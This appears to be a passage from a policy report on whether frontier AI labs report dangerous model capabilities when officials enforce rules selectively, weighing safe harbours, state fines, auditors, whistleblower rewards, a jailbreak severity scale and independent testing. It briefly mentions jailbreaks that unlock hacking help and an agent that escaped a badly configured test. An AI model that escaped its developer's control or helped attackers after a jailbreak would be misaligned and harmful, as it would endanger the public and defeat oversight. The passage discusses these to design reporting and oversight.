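This is unequal treatment for similar conduct, but it differs from favouritism in ways that matter to a lab deciding whether to report. The Commission published the terms in advance, and any company could accept them without giving anyone money or praise. A company earns the leniency by making promises about safety, including one to report incidents within fixed times. A company that thinks its fine is unfair can also go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce the fine.

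Nobody has said how large a discount companies would get for signing, a weakness the offer shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission's early policy on cooperation. A discount of 10% or 60% would honour the promise, so officials could choose a figure to please or annoy Washington and cite the Code as their reason. The European Commission is under real pressure because most of the companies concerned are American and the American government has already attacked the EU's fine on X.

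The Commission has held its new powers only since August 2, 2026, so its record is still too short to judge. Before it can fine a lab, it must set out its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer, which makes a contested fine by December unlikely. It can also ask a lab for documents without telling the public. The Commission's cases against X, including the one over Grok's sexualised images, are only a rough guide because they rest on a different law, the Digital Services Act.

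### Several enforcers at once

A lab that the White House favours may still face lawsuits from states. In June 2026 Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, although OpenAI's president had given $25 million to a committee that supports Trump. His office accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to children and dangerous advice.

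Those cases concern what ChatGPT told its users and relate only indirectly to hacking or weapons. Still, they give a lab reason to expect that its staff's warnings will appear in court, whatever the president thinks of the lab.

Federal bodies also act separately from one another. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports that the Federal Trade Commission was about to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Congress cannot fine a lab, but its committees can demand documents and ask officials why they did nothing about a danger.

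In the earlier example, the lab that officials forgive 80% of the penalty, but only if they catch it, stayed silent because silence cost it 6 on average and a report cost 20. If a state would also fine it 60 for concealment, with the same 0.3 chance of discovery, silence would cost 6 + 18 = 24 and the lab would report. The disfavoured lab, for which a report cost 45 and silence 30, would also report, because silence would now cost it 48. The same state fine corrects for both kinds of unequal treatment, and the state doesn't need to know which lab officials favour.

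Then suppose the report reaches the state, which sues over the danger it describes and costs the lab another 10. Reporting now costs the favoured lab 30 and the disfavoured lab 55, so both again choose not to report. A second enforcer therefore encourages reporting only if it punishes concealment much more heavily than the dangers that labs report. California is suing OpenAI over both, so the suit does not settle which kind of enforcer Bonta will be.

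A duty to report may also make disclosure look less hostile to officials. Emil Michael's memo treated Anthropic's public statements as a sign of hostility. When the law requires a lab to report, officials have less reason to suspect a publicity campaign, and the lab does not stand out if its rivals must report too. This benefit has been argued for but not demonstrated, and it depends on rivals believing they will be fined if they don't report.

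### Attempts to override state laws

State enforcement could disappear. Late in 2025, members of Congress tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general, including California's Bonta, objected that states needed the freedom to protect their residents (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The ban did not pass. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, and days later New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act (National Law Review).

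An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Trump's order set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones.

There are good reasons to want a single standard. Frontier models are sold everywhere, a lab may have to report the same incident to several offices by different deadlines, and state attorneys general are elected politicians who can also enforce the law selectively. A federal duty with a firm penalty could be better than all of the state laws. But if Congress overrode the states and left enforcement to an administration's discretion, a lab the administration favoured would have much less reason to fear being punished for not reporting.

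Even the prospect of an override weakens the duty to report. If the favoured lab thinks there is a 50% chance that the state's fine will be overridden before anyone discovers the danger, the fine adds 9 instead of 18 to the average cost of silence. Silence then costs 15 on average, less than the 20 for reporting.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's own, if the federal one is at least as strict. A lab that chooses to follow the federal standard does not have to report to California, but if it breaks that standard it also breaks California law, so the state could act against a lab that the federal government had excused. New York's law allows a similar substitution, according to Davis Polk.

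SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. Secrecy terms in a contract for classified work could plausibly create such a conflict, though a court would have to decide how far the exemption reaches. Because federal agencies choose which labs they contract with and on what terms, they could release one lab from part of its duty to report while its competitors remained bound.

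## Rules that could protect candid labs

State fines make silence more expensive, but they don't stop officials from punishing a lab for what it reports. Some proposed reforms would protect the lab that reports, and others would make a hidden danger easier to discover. In the earlier notation, a lab reports when

r + s + L − t ≤ p × f

where r, s and L are the ordinary, political and sales costs of reporting, t is customers' trust, p is the chance of discovery and f is the loss if caught.

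### Safe harbours written into law

Congress could promise labs something like the EPA's terms for polluters, under which officials do not punish those who promptly report a problem and fix it. This would lower the risk of being punished for reporting. But labs that report dangers seldom face a fine that officials could waive, and Anthropic's losses in 2026 came from procurement law and export controls.

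A useful safe harbour would also have to limit how officials can penalise a lab for what it reports. It could list actions officials may not take because of a report, such as cancelling a contract, designating the lab a supply chain risk or opening an investigation, and let the lab sue if they take them anyway. It would still have to allow officials to take protective steps against a dangerous model, provided they would take the same steps if they had learned of the danger another way.

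A hostile official could then say he was responding to the danger, not the report. Congress could make him prove that he would have acted the same way without the report, as SB 53 requires of a lab that dismisses an employee who reported a danger. That would help with contracts and designations, which leave written records, but would hardly help with a threatening phone call.

The usual objection is that immunity protects negligent labs. A lab could leave a test environment connected to the internet, report the resulting break-in and face no penalty. A rule can address this by protecting the report but not the conduct, so that victims can still sue, and by excluding late reports and repeated failures. Guerrero and Innes's findings on pollution also support limited rather than sweeping immunity. But each exclusion gives officials discretion, and a hostile official will find a report late or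 a failure reckless where a friendly one would not. Exclusions that depend on dates and documents are harder to apply selectively than those that depend on a lab's state of mind.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a different safe harbour, for outsiders who test models. Testers who attack a model's safeguards may be breaking the lab's terms of use, and the lab could close their accounts or threaten to sue. Protecting them raises p. This protection also depends less on officials' goodwill, because a tester could rely on it in court against the lab.

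### Reporting to a body that cannot punish

Pilots report their mistakes to NASA because NASA cannot suspend their licences. Trout and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run a similar voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, alongside a legal duty to disclose severe incidents. Confidential reporting should reduce s because the officials who impose penalties don't see who reported. It also reduces L and t because customers don't see who reported either.

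NIST is an awkward recipient for reports from a lab that fears the administration. It cannot punish anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the export control letter in June. A commerce secretary could ask NIST which lab had made a report. Congress could forbid NIST to identify the lab and give the head of the reporting office a fixed term, so that the White House could not replace that person as easily as it replaced Collin Burns at CAISI. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialist agencies for cybersecurity and biosecurity might each receive the reports in their own field. These agencies would understand the reports better, but more officials would then have information they could use against a lab.

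Even a strict secrecy rule would protect some reports better than others. A report that an agent escaped through a badly configured test reveals little about which lab sent it, because this could have happened at any of several labs. But a report of a new hacking ability that only one unreleased model has would identify the model's developer to anyone who follows the industry. Someone with authority also has to act on a serious danger, and to do that they usually need to know whose model it is. Confidential reporting is therefore better suited to near misses, which California's incident rules mostly leave out, than to the discoveries that labs have most reason to fear reporting.

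### A common scale for jailbreaks

On June 30, the day officials lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners working on it, and gives the scale's four measures: how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of tasks it covers, how easily an attacker could weaponize it, and how easily others could discover it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anthropic wrote that it wants developers and governments to discuss each jailbreak in consistent terms.

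A shared scale mainly makes r easier to predict. In an earlier example, a one-in-five chance that officials would impose a penalty of 80 for a report instead of 20 was enough to keep a lab silent. If a shared scale cut that chance to one in twenty, the average penalty for reporting would be 23, less than the 30 for silence, and the lab would report.

With the scale, Anthropic and the officials would have known which test to run, and Amodei would have learned more from a phone call that began with a proposed score than from a request to take the model down. The scale would not have settled the argument over Fable by itself, because the two sides disagreed about how much hacking ability Amazon's technique unlocked.

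The CJS scale limits what officials can do only if a law or published policy ties their responses to its scores. Such a rule could require a lab to withdraw a model within a day at CJS-4 and let models at CJS-1 stay on sale. If officials then banned one lab's model and spared another with the same score, the banned lab would have the comparable case that courts require in claims of selective prosecution.

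The scale's drafters also all develop AI models or sell access to them, so a lenient scale would spare them trouble. Their interests do conflict to some extent, since each company gains when a rival's flaw gets a high score, and Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's model to the government. Still, it would be safer for a government testing body or an independent panel to assign the scores. The baseline matters too, because if "capability gain" means gain over other public models, the same jailbreak will score lower whenever a rival releases a stronger model, even though the jailbreak is no less useful to a criminal. The scale also covers only hacking, so a lab with a biological finding would gain nothing from it.

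### A court test before a ban

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for giving the government more power to block dangerous models than it has under current law. The company then turned its proposals into a draft bill, which it circulated privately in Congress until Politico published the text on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

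This reduces s for a disfavoured lab. An angry official could no longer take a model off the market on his own authority, and the lab could read the criteria before deciding whether to report.

Many safety advocates disliked the draft. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or to outside evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

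Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the general approach in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, and that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz replies that a mistake with a frontier model may be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He wants a formal power that the lab can quickly challenge in court, in place of the improvised method that officials used on Fable.

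Congress could compromise between the two positions by letting Commerce block a model for a few days on limited evidence, then requiring the department to prove its case to a judge. A lab could plan for a ban of that length, but Commerce could use repeated short bans to harass it.

Officials could still use export controls to get around the draft, if Cimino is right that it would not replace those controls or the government's other national security powers. The June order was an export control, and in practice it took Fable offline for everyone. The restriction on other agencies would protect labs much better if it also covered orders that have the effect of a suspension.

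The draft does nothing about favouritism, because Commerce could choose never to take a friendly lab to court. It might also help a favoured lab by overriding state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In the earlier arithmetic, the favoured lab chose to report because of a state fine for concealment. Congress could address favouritism by letting a state attorney general petition the court when Commerce does not. Cimino has promised to revise the wording on state laws. He wants it to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that labs can shut their models down.

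Critics also say that fixed rules will adapt too slowly to new dangers. Hashim writes that under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and that only Congress could strengthen the rules. The draft's harm thresholds come from California law, and the break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's. Cimino concedes that it is probably time to revisit the thresholds. But an official who can rewrite a standard quickly can also rewrite it to target one company. Letting Commerce update the standards through public rules that bind every lab would take longer than a phone call but much less time than an act of Congress.

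It also matters that Anthropic wrote the draft. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. Cimino says federal policymakers wanted to see what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill. Anthropic has good reason to know which powers officials can abuse, because officials have used several against it, but it has no commercial reason to subject itself to strict rules. The public would not have seen the text without the leak, so lawmakers who take drafts from labs should publish them.

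The main rival to the draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities moved her to support the act's earlier discussion draft. A candid announcement can therefore lead to regulation of the whole industry. A lab that dislikes regulation will see this as a drawback of reporting, although its rivals would be regulated too.

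### Outside auditors

Under the White House Accord, labs promised to hire auditors, but these auditors report to the board, so they do little to raise p. Anthropic's draft would raise p a good deal by requiring an independent evaluator that found an imminent danger to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The lab could pay the evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

However, evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require them to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks. That seems right if the lab chooses its auditor and can change it every year. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator may be the government's only observer inside a lab.

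Officials who play favourites could abuse licensing by refusing a licence to a strict auditor of a friendly lab or withdrawing one from an auditor who clears a lab they dislike. Trout and colleagues would have private standards bodies accredit auditors, which keeps the decision away from both the labs and the administration. Another safeguard would be to assign auditors by lot and pay them from a fund that every lab contributes to.

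None of these rules will work until people agree on what an auditor should measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, arguing that the blueprint's audits and tests for severe risks depend on prerequisites it does not spell out.

### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Employees often know what their lab has kept quiet, so encouraging them to speak raises p. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them, and 20% to 30% unjustly lost their jobs. The ranges reflect cases where the facts are unclear. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, and half first took their concerns to someone inside the organisation.

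Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated office for AI that would accept anonymous tips, advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, and pay for information that leads to a penalty. They also recommend banning retaliation and offering witness protection to people who face violent threats.

Beri and Baker's sample can't show how well rewards work, because only four of the 30 people in it used a channel that could have paid them, and it includes only well-known cases in which the tip succeeded. Beri and Baker rely more on experiments in which rewards made people likelier to report, and on the record of the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty and recovered more than $4 billion through its programme between 2010 and 2023.

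Under California's SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million, the same percentages would give a whistleblower at most $300,000. By comparison, Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. To motivate a frontier lab's employees, a reward would have to be a share of much larger penalties or a fixed sum that didn't depend on the penalty. Labs would also need a legal duty to disclose dangerous capabilities, because a lab that lawfully keeps one secret has committed no violation to report.

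Rewards may attract false tips. Beri and Baker answer that false tips do little harm if the office can screen them out, but screening takes staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid 47 people. A hostile official could also use a weak tip as an excuse to investigate a lab they dislike.

An official friendly to the lab could defeat the scheme more easily by ignoring the tip, because the whistleblower gets no reward unless there is a penalty. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in the sample doubted that anyone would act on what they said, so even a suspicion of favouritism could keep people quiet. One remedy would be an AI law modelled on the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. An employee could then sue if officials did not, although the Justice Department can ask the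 court to dismiss such a suit under the existing act.

### Independent tests

Outside testers can find a danger without an insider's help, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. The security startup Gray Swan also publishes results from its own tests of several labs' models. If a lab expects such testers to find a danger soon after release, p is high whatever American officials think of the lab.

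Giving every lab the same test also helps expose selective enforcement. If published results for both Fable and GPT-5.5 had been available in June, officials who banned one and spared the other would have had to explain the difference or point to other evidence.

The US government can influence what the British institute sees, though it does not control the institute. A government tester needs early access to a model to find a danger before release, and the White House's secret review framework may limit what labs share with foreign governments. A private company can test any model on sale unless the lab closes its account. A safe harbour for testers would help protect that access. Neither kind of tester can easily examine a model that a lab uses only in-house.

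Published results can also help attackers by showing them which model to try and roughly what it can do. Testers can reduce that risk by publishing the score immediately and withholding the technique until labs have had time to fix the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar with their cryptographic discoveries. The delay needs a limit because outsiders can't check a finding while the details stay secret.

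### A week before release

Suppose a lab learns, a week before it plans to release a model, that the model can break into well-defended company networks. The lab can tell the government and risk a delay, or say nothing and release the model with its usual safeguards.

The two labs from the earlier examples each face a 0.3 chance of discovery. If caught, the favoured lab receives a penalty of only 20 instead of the usual 100, while the disfavoured lab faces a political penalty of 25 for reporting. We assume that 18 of the 25 comes from lost contracts and hostile investigations, and 7 from the risk of an unjustified ban. The table shows three reforms, each applied alone.

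| Rule | Favoured lab: report / silence | Disfavoured lab: report / silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 6: silent | 45 / 30: silent |
| Safe harbour for contracts and investigations | 20 / 6: silent | 27 / 30: reports |
| Court test before a ban | 20 / 6: silent | 38 / 30: silent |
| Independent tests, with published results | 20 / 24: reports | 45 / 72: reports |

Under the safe harbour, the disfavoured lab files its report during the week and, as pilots do, keeps a dated receipt in case officials later cancel a contract. The rule does not affect the favoured lab, which already had no fear of officials.

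The court test removes only the 7, which is too little to change the disfavoured lab's choice. If Commerce cannot bring its case to a judge by Monday, the model goes on sale, and officials who think it dangerous will be tempted to send another export control letter. A short emergency order would make that less likely.

The last row assumes that independent tests raise the chance of discovery to 0.6 and that a silent lab loses another 20 in sales when a result is published. The favoured lab's expected loss from silence is then 0.6 × (20 + 20) = 24. Without the lost sales it would be 12, and the lab would stay silent. The lab therefore discloses because of the lost sales, which officials cannot waive.

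The tests make the disfavoured lab report too, but they don't protect it. It loses 45 by reporting, whereas it used to lose 30 by staying silent. Adding the safe harbour reduces its loss to 27. With both rules in force, both labs report, but the favoured lab is only 4 better off than if it stayed silent. If officials let it turn outside testers away and the chance of discovery fell below 0.5, it would go back to staying silent.
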